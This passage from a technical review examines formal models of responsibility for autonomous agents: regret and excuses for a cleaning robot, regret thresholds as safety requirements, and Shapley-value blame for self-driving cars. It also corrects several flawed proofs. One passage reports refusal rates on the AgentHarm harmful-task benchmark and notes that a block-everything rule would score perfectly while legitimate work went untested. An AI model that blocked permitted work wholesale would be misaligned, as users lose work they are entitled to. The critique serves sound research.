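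Grandi and colleagues also consider a more cautious comparison, under which one outcome beats another at a given rank only if it meets every duty the other meets and at least one more. Giving the toy to Adam and giving it to Beth are then incomparable, because each meets a duty that the other violates. Counting duties instead makes the two outcomes equally good. Parker and colleagues use counting so that the robot can always compare two outcomes.

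### Why one duty at a time misleads

The simplest way to extend passive responsibility to several duties is to apply the old test to each duty separately. Suppose Anna has to mop the floor and empty the bins but does nothing all day, and nobody interferes. If Anna could have mopped the floor but had no way to empty the bins, it is responsible only for the floor. If it had time for both, it is responsible for both. The case is harder when Anna had time for either task but not both. Because it could have done either one, under this test it is responsible for both failures, just as if it had had time for both tasks.

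Parker and colleagues therefore require consistency, which means that a single alternative strategy could have reversed every result in the set. Parker's consistent regret rests on the same condition. In the intermediate case, Anna is responsible for the dirty floor and for the full bins individually, but not for the two together.

An accuser can be consistent and still leave things out. In the next example, Anna has two strategies, and what it can finish depends on which hall Ben is in.

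| Strategy | Ben in the east hall | Ben in the west hall |
|---|---|---|
| S | Floor and bins | Tables |
| T | Nothing | Floor and bins |

If Anna follows T and Ben is in the east hall, nothing gets done, and S would have taken care of the floor and the bins. If Anna follows S and Ben is in the west hall, T would have done both, but Anna has at least wiped the tables, which T would have left dirty. An accuser who mentioned only the floor and the bins would make the two failures look equally bad. The second requirement, completeness, is that the set include every duty whose result the alternative would have changed, for better or worse.

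One definition meets both requirements. Let Sat(H) be the list of all the robot's duties, each marked "met" or "violated" according to what happened in the course of events H. If H is what happened and H′ is what would have happened under the alternative strategy s′, the agent is responsible via s′ for

X = Sat(H) \ Sat(H′),

which is everything on the first list that is not also on the second. The set is consistent because s′ would have reversed every item in it, and complete because any duty missing from it has the same result in H and H′. An agent is passively responsible for X if some alternative produces X in this way. With Ben in the west hall, Anna's set under S is "floor violated, bins violated, tables met", and if the duties share a rank its score is −1. Under T with Ben in the east hall, the set is "floor violated, bins violated", with a score of −2.

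### Accusations and excuses

Parker and colleagues compare attributing responsibility to a trial in which an accuser names an alternative strategy that would have prevented the bad result. By itself this is a harsh test. Suppose Anna can start at either end of the hall, and Ben will be at one of them, but Anna cannot tell which. Anna will finish both the floor and the bins if it starts at the end away from Ben, and neither if it starts at his end. Whichever end Anna chooses, an accuser may later be able to name the other as the choice that would have worked.

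The accused can offer an excuse by pointing to something else that might have happened. Parker and colleagues define a weak excuse as a possible behaviour of the other agents under which the chosen strategy would have done strictly better than the one the accuser names. Anna has a weak excuse here, since Ben might have been at the other end. Excuses apply only when the set X is no better than an empty one, because it is unclear what it would mean to excuse a good result.

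Parker and colleagues call an agent's responsibility for X inexcusable if the agent is passively responsible for X via some alternative and has no weak excuse against that alternative. For a single duty, this is almost the same as the strong passive responsibility that De Giacomo and colleagues defined a year later.

When an agent has several duties, being inexcusably responsible for a failure does not always mean that it should have acted differently. Suppose Anna has time for exactly one of two equally important tasks, nobody can interfere, and it mops the floor. Emptying the bins would have been just as good, so Anna has no weak excuse, which requires that mopping do strictly better in some case. Anna is then inexcusably responsible for "bins violated, floor met". Citing only "bins violated" would be technically correct, but Anna's choice was blameless. The whole set scores zero because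 the tasks are equally important, so it causes no problem when the robot compares strategies. But anyone who used the definition to assign penalties afterwards would have to consider the whole set.

### Strong excuses run in a circle

A weak excuse requires only that the chosen strategy would have done slightly better than the accuser's alternative in one case, even if the alternative would have done far better in the actual case. Parker and colleagues therefore consider a strong excuse, which requires a case where the chosen strategy would have beaten the alternative by at least as much as it actually lost by. They find this more appealing at first, but reject it because of the following example, in which Anna and Ben each have three strategies.

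| Anna's strategy | Ben's first | Ben's second | Ben's third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Floor, bins, tables | Floor, bins | Nothing |
| Q | Nothing | Floor, bins, tables | Floor, bins |
| R | Floor, bins | Nothing | Floor, bins, tables |

If Anna follows Q and Ben follows his first strategy, nothing gets done, whereas P would have finished all three tasks. Q does better than P in the other two columns, but only by one task (the tables) in the second and two (the floor and the bins) in the third. Anna therefore has no strong excuse, so it should have preferred P to Q.

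Now suppose Anna follows R and Ben follows his second strategy. Q would have finished three more tasks, and R never beats Q by more than two, so Anna should have preferred Q to R. Finally, suppose Anna follows P and Ben follows his third strategy. R would have finished three more tasks, and P never beats R by more than two, so Anna should have preferred R to P. By these verdicts, P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than P. An agent that took them as advice could never settle on a strategy. Ranking the tasks differently would not help, because losing all three is worse than losing any one or two of them under every ranking.

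Weak excuses avoid the circle because each of P, Q and R has a weak excuse against the other two, so none of them counts as worse.

### From verdicts to a choice of strategy

To use any of this before acting, the robot must sum up each strategy by a single set of results from one possible course of events. As Parker's workshop paper had already found, listing every duty the robot might be responsible for violating under a strategy does not work, because the list can combine failures that would never occur together.

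The robot must still choose which course of events to judge a strategy by. The best one is a poor guide because, if Ben can make every task impossible, every strategy, even not trying, has a case in which Anna is responsible for nothing. Parker and colleagues therefore use the worst set across everything the others might do. This measure can never be positive, because the robot can always compare a strategy with itself, which gives the empty set.

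In their abstract, Parker and colleagues say that choosing this way minimises an agent's "expected degree of responsibility". Their model contains no probabilities, so "expected" does not have the meaning it has in expected utility. In the warehouse with an 80% chance of help, the best attainable result averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 tasks. The average regret of a strategy is 9 minus its average result, which gives 1 for A, 2.6 for B, 4 for C and 5 for D. Strategy A has the least average regret and also maximises expected utility. With given probabilities, minimising average regret and maximising average performance always pick the same strategy, because the robot's choice does not affect the best attainable result. When the regret rule picks a different strategy from expected utility, it is because the rule uses the worst case instead of the average.

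### Least passive responsibility is least regret

The first of the three main theorems is that a strategy minimises passive responsibility exactly when it minimises worst-case regret. Parker and colleagues define regret as a set of duties, without using utilities. An agent's regret when comparing what happened, H, with what might have happened, H′, is Sat(H) \ Sat(H′). A strategy's regret is the worst such set over all behaviours of the other agents and all alternatives.

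The proof is short. The set that an agent regrets when it thinks of an alternative is the same set that it is passively responsible for via that alternative. For every strategy, the worst regret and the worst responsibility are therefore the worst members of the same collection, so they are equal, and any strategy that minimises one also minimises the other.

The match with regret follows largely from the definitions. The substantive requirements are consistency and completeness, which rule out the duty-by-duty sets that have no such match. The symbolic version also agrees with Savage's subtraction. Suppose that, within one rank, H meets x duties and H′ meets z. Duties with the same result in both drop out of the set, each duty met only in H adds a point, and each met only in H′ subtracts one, so the score is x − z. When all the duties share a rank, symbolic regret is the number of tasks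 by which the robot fell short.

The same calculation fixes a fault in Parker's earlier version. There, the relative importance of two values depended on a third, so an agent could prefer a plan that was worse in every case. Under the counting rule, subtracting what two outcomes share with some third outcome never changes which of the two is better. Numerical weights would have the same property. Designers can no longer make one duty matter more when another is met, but they can often get the same effect by writing a single duty that covers both, such as sweeping the floor and then mopping it.

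### An agent with an excuse for everything

The second theorem is that a strategy minimises inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when no alternative dominates it.

Suppose first that nothing dominates Anna's strategy s, and that an accuser names an alternative s′ that would have done better on this occasion. Then s′ cannot do at least as well as s against every behaviour of the others, because it would dominate s. So s does strictly better against some behaviour, and that behaviour is a weak excuse. Anna can therefore excuse every bad result that s may lead to, and the worst inexcusable responsibility of s is no worse than the empty set, the best possible value.

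Now suppose that some s′ does dominate s. Then s′ does strictly better than s against at least one behaviour of the others, and never does worse. If that behaviour occurs, the accuser can name s′ and Anna has no excuse. Some strategy is always undominated, and an undominated strategy carries no inexcusable blame, so s does not minimise inexcusable blame.

This result shows that an agent that maximises expected utility can easily pass the excuse test. If the agent gives every behaviour of the others some probability above zero, it never follows a dominated strategy, because the dominating strategy would have a higher expected utility. It therefore always has a weak excuse. The test can detect careless planning, but not the error of a maximiser whose only mistake is a bad estimate.

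### Doing both at once

The third theorem is that at least one strategy always satisfies both tests, so an agent can use both without having to fail one to satisfy the other.

To see why, take any strategy s with the smallest worst-case regret. One exists because there are finitely many distinct strategies. If nothing dominates s, it passes both tests. If some t dominates s, then t does at least as well as s against every behaviour of the others. The best result attainable against each behaviour is the same for both, so t never has more regret than s and also has the smallest worst-case regret. If t is dominated too, the same argument applies again. Each step moves to a strategy that is never worse and sometimes better, so no strategy can repeat, and the steps must eventually reach one that nothing dominates.

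An agent sometimes needs to check for domination as well as regret. Suppose the warehouse robot has a further strategy that finishes seven tasks if the worker helps and three if he blocks. Its regrets are 3 and 2, so its largest regret is the same as B's. A robot that considered only the largest regret might choose this strategy, although B finishes as many tasks when the worker helps and one more when he blocks. Parker and colleagues recommend that an agent minimise both kinds of responsibility, because an excuse may reduce responsibility without removing it.

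### Excuses in the warehouse

For the original four strategies, the results are as follows.

| Strategy | Worst accusation | Excuse | Tasks it must still answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worker blocks: C does 5 more | Worker helps: A does 5 more than C | 0 |
| B | Worker helps: A does 3 more | Worker blocks: B does 4 more than A | 0 |
| C | Worker helps: A does 5 more | Worker blocks: C does 5 more than A | 0 |
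| D | Worker helps: A does 6 more | Worker blocks: D does 4 more than A | 3 |

The accusations are again the largest regrets, so B minimises passive responsibility. The robot has an excuse for A, B and C against every alternative. It has an excuse for D against A, because A finishes nothing if the worker blocks, but the accuser can name B instead. B completes three more tasks than D when the worker helps and no fewer when he blocks, so a robot that follows D has no excuse for leaving those three undone. C also dominates D, but by only one task in each case.

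Strong excuses would single out B, which wins by at least as much as it loses by against every other strategy. A lacks a strong excuse against B because it loses to B by four tasks and beats it by only three, and C lacks one because it loses to B by two and beats it by one. Because the worker has only two behaviours, one strategy has a strong excuse against another exactly when its two results add up to at least as much. The sums are 10 for A, 11 for B, 10 for C and 8 for D, and since sums can be ranked, the comparisons cannot form a circle. But adding the two results amounts to treating help and obstruction as equally likely, which nothing in the model justifies.

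The weak test has the opposite problem. Suppose the worker has helped every day for a year, and the robot has followed C throughout and finished half its tasks. The robot still has a weak excuse, because the worker might have blocked it on any of those days. Most supervisors would reject that excuse but accept a similar one from a robot that met a stranger each morning. The two cases differ only in how likely the robot was to be blocked.

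### Explaining a choice by its duties

Parker and colleagues expect an agent's explanations to mean more to people without technical training if it states regret as a set of duties rather than as a number. A numerical agent might explain that it rejected a strategy with a regret of 0.8 because another had a regret of 0.4. A symbolic agent could report that both strategies lead, in the worst case, to an avoidable violation of the first duty, but that the one it chose would at least fulfil the second.

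This is plausible. A supervisor can check whether the robot really could have emptied the bins, and can object that the bins matter more than the designer thought, but a figure of 0.4 gives the supervisor little to dispute. However, Parker and colleagues do not report trying the explanations on anyone, and their comparison favours the symbolic agent, because an agent with numerical weights can also list the duties whose sum makes up its regret. A record of which duties were at stake helps the listener, and a numerical agent can keep one too.

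The list also has weaknesses as an explanation. Several worst sets may have the same score, so the robot could truthfully cite the bins to one person and the windows to another. With ten interchangeable tasks, as in the warehouse, the set is no more informative than the number of tasks in it. A listener who hears about the worst case will also want to know how likely it was, and this robot has no way to tell them.

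### Doubts about the worst case

Parker and colleagues doubt that a robot should always minimise worst-case regret, because another undominated strategy may have a higher regret in the worst case but do much better overall. Suppose Ben has ten possible behaviours. One strategy falls three tasks short of the best attainable result against every one of them. Another matches the best result against nine and falls four short against the tenth. A robot that minimises worst-case regret would pick the first, but most people would choose the second unless they had reason to think the tenth behaviour common. Parker and colleagues find it hard to say what "overall" means here, because their agents don't know how likely the other agents are to behave in any particular way. For some applications they would require only that the robot avoid dominated strategies, but in the warehouse that leaves A, B and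 C, with no way to choose among them.

The strict ranking makes the problem worse. Suppose Anna's highest duty is to keep a fire exit clear, and the five cleaning tasks rank below it. Anna can guard the exit all day and clean nothing, or it can clean everything and leave the exit unwatched, in which case Ben might block it with a trolley. At worst, guarding leaves five cleaning tasks undone for no reason, while cleaning results in an avoidable violation of the highest duty. The regret rule therefore keeps Anna at the exit, however unlikely Ben is to block it and however dirty the floor is. An agent with probabilities and weights could at least judge whether the risk justified a day without cleaning.

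The model also assumes that Anna knows the starting state exactly and the effect of every combination of actions, but has no idea which actions Ben will choose. Parker and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions, by giving the agent only partial information about its surroundings or by letting it reason about the values and rationality of other agents. They leave open where the duties come from, and suggest that a language model might translate them into formulas.

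Parker and colleagues also do not offer a way to compute the answer at a realistic scale. Their definitions compare each of an agent's strategies with every other, against everything the other agents might do. If Anna and Ben each have two moves at every step and Anna can see what Ben has done so far, she has 128 distinct strategies for three steps and more than two billion for five. Parker and colleagues say a practical version would need a different representation of strategies, and they do not analyse how hard the problem is. They consider only one agent at a time, so their results do not cover duties that only a group could have fulfilled.

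### Regret thresholds as safety requirements

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose a more direct use of regret. They work in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that specifies what a system must do. They want engineers to set thresholds for regret in advance. Below 0.6, an agent may continue its routine unless something unexpected happens. From 0.6 it must switch to more protective behaviour, and above a higher, critical threshold it must hand over to a person.

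The index that they compare with these thresholds is

min(1, P × S / T).

P starts from 0.1 and grows exponentially with the number of recent prompts to the user. S is a weighted sum of how slowly the user responds, how often they refuse and how often they give up. T is the user's trust, which starts at 1. In one example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the usual five seconds. The index is about 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and about 0.56 after five, when less trust remains.

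This formula does not compare what the agent did with what it could have done, although Almohammadi and colleagues define regret as that comparison and ask engineers to work through situations in which a better action was available. The index rises when a user is slow or unwilling and the agent keeps asking. It may be a useful measure of friction, but a robot could have a high index after doing the best thing possible, or a low one after a serious and avoidable mistake that the user did not notice.

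Their main evidence is a simulation with invented data, in which they ran each version of the system 100 times for 100 steps. They report that when the sensor for unexpected events was frozen, trust collapsed in 96% of runs under a system that relied on that sensor alone, and in none under theirs. Their system also reacted after about 4 steps instead of 72. These results are unsurprising, because their system reads the user's behaviour, while the other system's only sensor had stopped working. Trust is also part of the index, and they use the index's own threshold to decide whether an alarm is false, so a needless intervention above the threshold is not counted as an error. They acknowledge this last limitation. They also attribute some of the benefit to the recovery of trust, although trust can only fall under their formula.

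The other test used AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios in which someone asks an AI agent to carry out a harmful task with tools. Almohammadi and colleagues applied the index to records of what seven language models had already done. The share of tasks refused or blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. For the other five models, which had refused fewer than 7% of the tasks, the share changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and for one it fell. The researchers conclude that the method can strengthen a model's safety training but not replace it.

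Even the gains are weak evidence about regret. They replaced the user's response time with a severity score that they had assigned to each kind of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. With their default settings, and no refusals or abandoned tasks in the sum, the index passes 0.6 at the second tool use for cybercrime and at the seventh for copyright. The test therefore shows that an agent can be stopped after a few steps if someone has already labelled its task as severe. Because every scenario was harmful, a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and they report no test on legitimate work.

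Almohammadi and colleagues call their results initial evidence of feasibility, and have yet to check the index against people's judgments or data from systems in use. They have shown that a program can compute the index from ordinary logs, but neither test measured regret, so the tests don't show that a threshold for regret makes an agent safer. A threshold for regret in Savage's sense would also have to be achievable. In the warehouse, every strategy has a largest regret of at least three tasks, so a limit of two would rule out all four strategies.

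## Two cars at a snowy junction that weigh responsibility against reward

Anna, the cleaning robot, could not consider how likely Ben was to get in its way, or accept a small risk of failing one duty to fulfil less important ones. Chunyan Mu of the University of Aberdeen and Muhammad Najib of Heriot-Watt University remove both limits. In their models, agents know how likely each action is to succeed, responsibility is measured as a number, and an agent can accept some responsibility in exchange for reward.

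The main example comes from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction at right angles, and neither faces a light or sign requiring it to give way. They crash if neither stops. A car that brakes may slide and fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The table gives the probability of a crash.

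| | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 brakes | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Car 1 drives on | 0.6 | 1 |

### Responsibility as a fraction

The two researchers had already tried another measure in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025), which turned the active and passive responsibility of Parker and colleagues into fractions. In the paper's example, someone throws a ball to two agents, each of which either tries to catch it or skips. The agents collide if both try, and the ball drops if both skip. Suppose each agent skips half the time, so that all four combinations are equally likely.

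If both agents try and collide, agent 1's passive degree depends on the ways the collision could have been avoided. Agent 1 could have brought about only one of the three by changing its own action, so its degree is 1/3. (Mu and colleagues' printed formula for this case includes the collision itself in place of one of the ways to avoid it, which makes no difference when the chance of skipping is one half.) The active degree is the share of an outcome's probability that comes from cases where the agent acts as it did. If both agents skip, for example, agent 1 has ensured that they do not collide. The chance of not colliding is 3/4 and the chance that agent 1 skips is 1/2, so its active degree is 2/3.

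These fractions are hard to interpret. Agent 2's degrees are the same as agent 1's, so the two passive degrees add up to 2/3 and the two active degrees to 4/3. They also depend on the agents' habits. If each agent skips only a tenth of the time, agent 1's passive degree for the same collision is 0.47, even though its options are the same.

### Dividing up an avoidable risk

For the junction, Mu and Najib measure responsibility with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It divides a total among agents by averaging what each adds to every group of the others, and the shares sum to the total. The calculation needs a number v(A) for every group A. Mu and Najib define v(A) as the lowest crash probability possible if the cars in A stick to the strategies they chose and all the other cars do whatever best prevents a crash.

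Suppose that neither car brakes. The four numbers then come straight from the table:

- v(no cars) = 0.12, because both cars are free to brake.
- v(car 1) = 0.6, because car 1 drives on and car 2 brakes.
- v(car 2) = 0.2, because car 2 drives on and car 1 brakes.
- v(both cars) = 1.

One can picture both cars braking at first and then switching, one at a time, to what they actually did. If car 1 switches first, the risk goes from 0.12 to 0.6, a rise of 0.48. If it switches after car 2, the risk goes from 0.2 to 1, a rise of 0.8. Its degree of responsibility is the average of the two, and car 2's degree follows in the same way:

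- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

For n agents the formula is

Dᵢ = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(J with i) − v(J)),

where the sum runs over every group J that does not contain agent i, and |J| is the number of agents in J. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of J switch before i does.

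The two degrees of responsibility add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk of a crash that would have remained if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for it. Under Shi and Naumov's strict test, neither car would be responsible at all, because neither can guarantee that there is no crash. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls such a case a responsibility gap.

Car 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes are better. If s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities that each car stops if it brakes, then when neither brakes, the degree of responsibility is s₁(1 − s₂/2) for car 1 and s₂(1 − s₁/2) for car 2. Mu and Najib remark that if car 2 could always stop, it would seem reasonable to hold it more responsible than car 1. With s₂ = 1, the formulas give car 2 the higher degree, 0.6 compared with 0.4 for car 1.

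The same formula gives a car with no working brakes a degree of responsibility of zero and leaves car 1 with 0.8. An owner who neglects the brakes therefore lowers the car's responsibility at every junction it drives through. This flaw arises because the model leaves out the owner's earlier decision about maintenance. If the model included that decision, good brakes would be among the things that could have prevented the crash, and the owner would bear part of the responsibility.

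Mu and Najib describe their notion as backward-looking, but the degree of responsibility depends only on the strategies, not on what then happens. If car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on, car 2's degree is 0.08 whether or not they crash. A car can therefore work out its degree before it reaches the junction, which is useful for planning. Because the degree ignores the outcome, it can also conflict with the yes-or-no test that Mu and Najib start from, which is close to the contributive responsibility of Parker and colleagues. When car 1 brakes, no group's strategies make a crash certain, so car 2 is not responsible for the risk under the test, even though the formula gives it a degree of 0.08.

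### Properties that hold and properties that fail

Mu and Najib list several properties in favour of their measure. Three of them hold, as they do for the Shapley value in general:

- Efficiency: the degrees add up to the avoidable part of the risk, here 0.88.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group have the same degree.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group has a degree of zero.

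They also claim monotonicity, meaning that an agent's responsibility never falls when the outcome is widened to include more cases, as long as the wider outcome is avoidable. This is false, as an example with one car shows. Suppose the car is certain to crash if it drives on. If it brakes, it will not crash but has a 90% chance of arriving late. If the car drives on, its degree of responsibility for the crash is 1 − 0 = 1. For the wider outcome "crashes or arrives late", the lowest possible probability is 0.9, so its degree is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

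The proof goes wrong in its last step. Mu and Najib correctly show that, for every group A, v(A) is at least as large for the wider outcome as for the narrower one. They then conclude that the degrees must be ordered the same way. But a degree is calculated from differences between values of v, and widening the outcome can raise the value being subtracted more than the value it is subtracted from.

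The late car is also a counterexample to their claim that degrees are exactly additive for two outcomes that cannot both occur. A car that crashes does not arrive at all, so it cannot both crash and arrive late. The car's degree is 1 for crashing and 0 for arriving late, so additivity would give 1 for doing one or the other, but the degree is 0.1.

The figure of 0.1 makes some sense, because something was very likely to go wrong whatever the car did. But whoever defines the outcome has a good deal of influence over the figure. A manufacturer that reported its cars' responsibility for "incidents", and counted late arrivals among them, could make a car look almost blameless even if it chose an action that was certain to cause a crash. A designer who uses this measure should therefore define each serious harm as a separate outcome.

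Listing harms separately is not always enough either. Mu and Najib claim that an agent's degree for "one harm or another" is never more than the sum of its degrees for the two harms (sub-additivity). Their proof uses the inequality

min (f + g) ≤ min f + min g,

which is the wrong way round. A single choice that has to keep both f and g low can do no better than two choices that each deal with one of them, so the left side is at least as large as the right.

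The claim itself is also false. Suppose a robot has to deliver two parcels. On the first route it is certain to lose exactly one, and each parcel is equally likely to be lost. On the second it has a 50% chance of losing both and a 50% chance of losing neither. Each parcel has a 50% chance of being lost on either route, so a robot that takes the first route has a degree of zero for each parcel. But its degree for losing at least one parcel is 0.5, because the first route makes that loss certain and the second would have halved the chance. If the customer needs both parcels, this is the number that matters, and no penalty on the separate losses would reflect it.

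### When safer driving brings more blame

A more serious objection to the Shapley value concerns incentives, and it applies even where the proofs are sound. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied how to divide blame among agents that work together and fall short of the best result they could have achieved. Their version of the Shapley value starts from what the agents did and lets them improve one at a time, whereas Mu and Najib in effect start from the best the agents could have done and switch them one at a time to what they did. Averaged over all the orders, both calculations give 0.64 and 0.24 at the junction.

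Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that a method of assigning blame should be performance-monotonic, meaning that if the other agents keep their strategies, an agent that switches to a strategy with an equal or better overall result should not receive more blame. The Shapley value fails this test. Suppose that on another road car 1 can stop or drive on, and car 2 can go straight or swerve. The crash probabilities are as follows.

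| | Car 2 goes straight | Car 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 stops | 0 | 0.9 |
| Car 1 drives on | 1 | 0.9 |

Car 1 drives on. If car 2 goes straight, its degree is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05. Swerving makes a crash slightly less likely, but the degree is then ½ × (0.9 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.45. It is higher because half of the average covers the case where car 1 stops, in which swerving raises the probability of a crash from 0 to 0.9.

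A penalty on responsibility can change what car 2 does. Suppose that car 1 has a human driver who will not stop, that a crash reduces car 2's reward by one unit, and that each unit of responsibility reduces it by λ. Swerving raises car 2's expected reward by 0.1 because it makes a crash less likely, but it also adds a responsibility penalty of 0.4λ. When λ is above 0.25, car 2 prefers a certain crash to swerving. This problem does not arise at the snowy junction, because braking there always lowers both the risk of a crash and the car's own degree of responsibility.

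Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no formula can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and performance monotonicity together. To see why, suppose the risk in the example is 0.9 instead of 1 when car 1 drives on and car 2 goes straight. If car 2 goes straight, it now adds nothing to any group, so the null-player property requires that it receive no blame. If it swerves, neither car could have lowered the risk by changing its own action alone, so symmetry and efficiency require that each receive 0.45. But the risk is 0.9 in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires that car 2 receive the same blame in both.

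They compare the Shapley value with two methods that do not satisfy efficiency. Marginal contribution measures an agent's responsibility by the improvement it could have made alone. Average participation, which they introduce, takes the improvement each group could have made, divides it equally among the members whose behaviour matters, and averages over all groups. The methods give the following figures for the two examples, with a risk of 1 when both cars go straight on the second road.

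| Method | Junction: car 1 | Junction: car 2 | Junction: total | Car 2 goes straight | Car 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Both alternatives reward car 2 for swerving. Marginal contribution assigns more total blame than there was avoidable risk, and average participation assigns less. For an agent that will use the number to choose its next action, the right direction seems more important than the right total, but the total may matter more for a court or an insurer that must divide a bill.

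The problem also appeared in a simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, in which two agents steered the same figure across a grid full of hazards. The second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so, and it planned its interventions using a model of how the first would behave. The second agent performs best when this model is correct, so a method that encourages good performance should blame it least then. Marginal contribution and average participation blamed it least when the model was correct, but the Shapley value did not.

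All these methods require the agents' strategies as input, and nobody can determine a car's probability of braking from a single crossing. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a best estimate typically blamed an agent too much, and that the error grew with the uncertainty. One can instead assign each agent the least blame that fits any plausible account of its behaviour. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to letting one innocent person suffer. This approach never blames an agent too much, but it assigns less of the total blame as the evidence gets worse.

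### Reward minus responsibility

Mu and Najib build the degree into the agent's goal. Each car maximises

uᵢ = expected reward − λ × Dᵢ,

where λ is the price of a unit of responsibility. The agent is still maximising a utility function, but one with an extra term. What each car should do depends on the other, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own.

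In their worked example, car 1 receives 3 for braking and 2 for driving on, while car 2 receives 1 for braking and 3 for driving on. In a crash, car 1 loses 3 and car 2 loses 1. Car 1's higher reward for braking is odd, since both cars are supposed to want a short journey. With λ = 10, they report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. The cars would then crash half the time, although the penalty on responsibility is meant to discourage crashes and the risk would be only 12% if both braked.

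Mu and Najib's result does not follow from their own definitions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that cars 1 and 2 brake. The example gives car 1 a degree of responsibility of 0 for all values of x₁ and x₂, and car 2 a degree of 0.2x₁ − 0.32x₁x₂. If neither car brakes, both degrees are then zero, but Mu and Najib had earlier calculated 0.64 and 0.24 for this case. If both brake, car 2's degree is −0.12, and a degree can't be negative. They seem to have derived the formula by counting only crashes in which car 1 brakes and slides while car 2 drives on.

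The rewards are also wrong. Mu and Najib define an agent's utility over all possible outcomes, but their formula for car 2 counts rewards only when there is a crash, so car 2 gains nothing by crossing safely. The formula for car 1 has the same fault and an arithmetic error, with a coefficient of −1.6 where the same calculation gives −0.4. If we correct only the arithmetic, car 1 always prefers to brake and the reported equilibrium disappears.

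Starting again from the definitions, the probability of a crash is

(1 − 0.8x₁)(1 − 0.4x₂),

and the Shapley formula gives

- D₁ = (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂)
- D₂ = (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁).

These match the earlier figures when neither car brakes, and a car that is certain to brake has a degree of zero. Now compare braking with driving on. For car 1, the gain from braking is

1 + 2.4(1 − 0.4x₂) + λ(0.64 − 0.16x₂).

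The first term is the extra reward for braking, the second is the saving in expected crash costs and the third is the saving in penalties. All three are positive as long as λ isn't negative, so car 1 always brakes. It would brake even without any penalty, and even if its rewards for braking and driving on were swapped.

For car 2, the gain from braking is

−2 + 0.4(1 − 0.8x₁) + λ(0.24 − 0.16x₁).

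If car 1 is certain to brake, this is 0.08λ − 1.92, which is positive only if λ is more than 24. There are therefore two possible results, except when λ is exactly 24 and car 2 is indifferent.

| Price of responsibility | Car 1 | Car 2 | Crash probability | Car 1's reward | Car 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 24 | Brakes | Drives on | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| λ above 24 | Brakes | Brakes | 0.12 | 2.64 | 0.88 |

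The rewards in the table include expected crash losses but not penalties. With the penalty weight of 10 that Mu and Najib chose, car 2 incurs a penalty of 0.8 and drives on, as it would with no penalty. With a weight above 24, the risk falls by eight percentage points, and the cars' combined reward falls from 5.2 to 3.52.

Their definition of the general task also needs repair. It requires an equilibrium that satisfies a formula φ, and it penalises agents for their responsibility for the same φ. At the junction φ is the crash, so the task would require an equilibrium in which the cars crash. A designer would need one formula for what the system must achieve and another for the harm its agents are held responsible for.

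### How hard the calculation is

Neither the degree nor the equilibrium is easy to compute for many agents. With two cars, the Shapley formula compares two groups for each car, but with twenty it compares 2¹⁹, or 524,288. For each group, a program must find the lowest crash probability the remaining agents could achieve, which standard methods can do in polynomial time. The program needs little memory because it can process the groups one at a time and keep only a running total, and this lets Mu and Najib place the problem in PSPACE.

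They prove the same bound for checking formulas in a logic that can express, for example, that a car's degree of responsibility for a crash is at most 0.1. Mu and colleagues had proved it for their earlier fractions. In both papers the bound also covers finding an equilibrium, because a program can write the conditions for one as polynomial equations and inequalities and decide within PSPACE whether they have a solution. The proofs give upper limits, and neither paper reports running the algorithms on a larger case.

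The method for finding equilibria assumes that each agent's utility is linear in its own action probabilities. This is true at the junction, where each car chooses once. Mu and Najib claim it for every outcome defined by reaching or avoiding some state, which is too strong. Their agents have no memory, so an agent that returns to a state must use the same probabilities again. If a car has two chances to enter the junction and takes each with probability x, it enters at some point with probability 2x − x², which is not linear. They also admit that goals with a time limit may need strategies with memory, which their method does not cover.

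### Who sets the price of responsibility

Car 2's behaviour depends entirely on whether λ is above or below 24, so whoever chooses λ decides whether it brakes. Mu and Najib call λ a coefficient and give no reason for using 10. In their earlier paper with Oren, they let the agent's utility be any polynomial function of its reward and its responsibility, and suggest regarding different functions as different norms imposed on the agents, with the penalty as a sanction. The size of the penalty is then up to whoever has authority over the system, but they do not show how to choose it. One of their two worked equilibria gives responsibility no weight and the other leaves out reward, so neither involves a trade-off.

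Manufacturers are unlikely to choose a high λ on their own. At the junction, a λ above 24 lowers car 2's reward by 1.92 units and raises that of car 1, the only other party in the model, by 0.24. A company that sold car 2 would be giving its customers slower journeys mainly to benefit other people.

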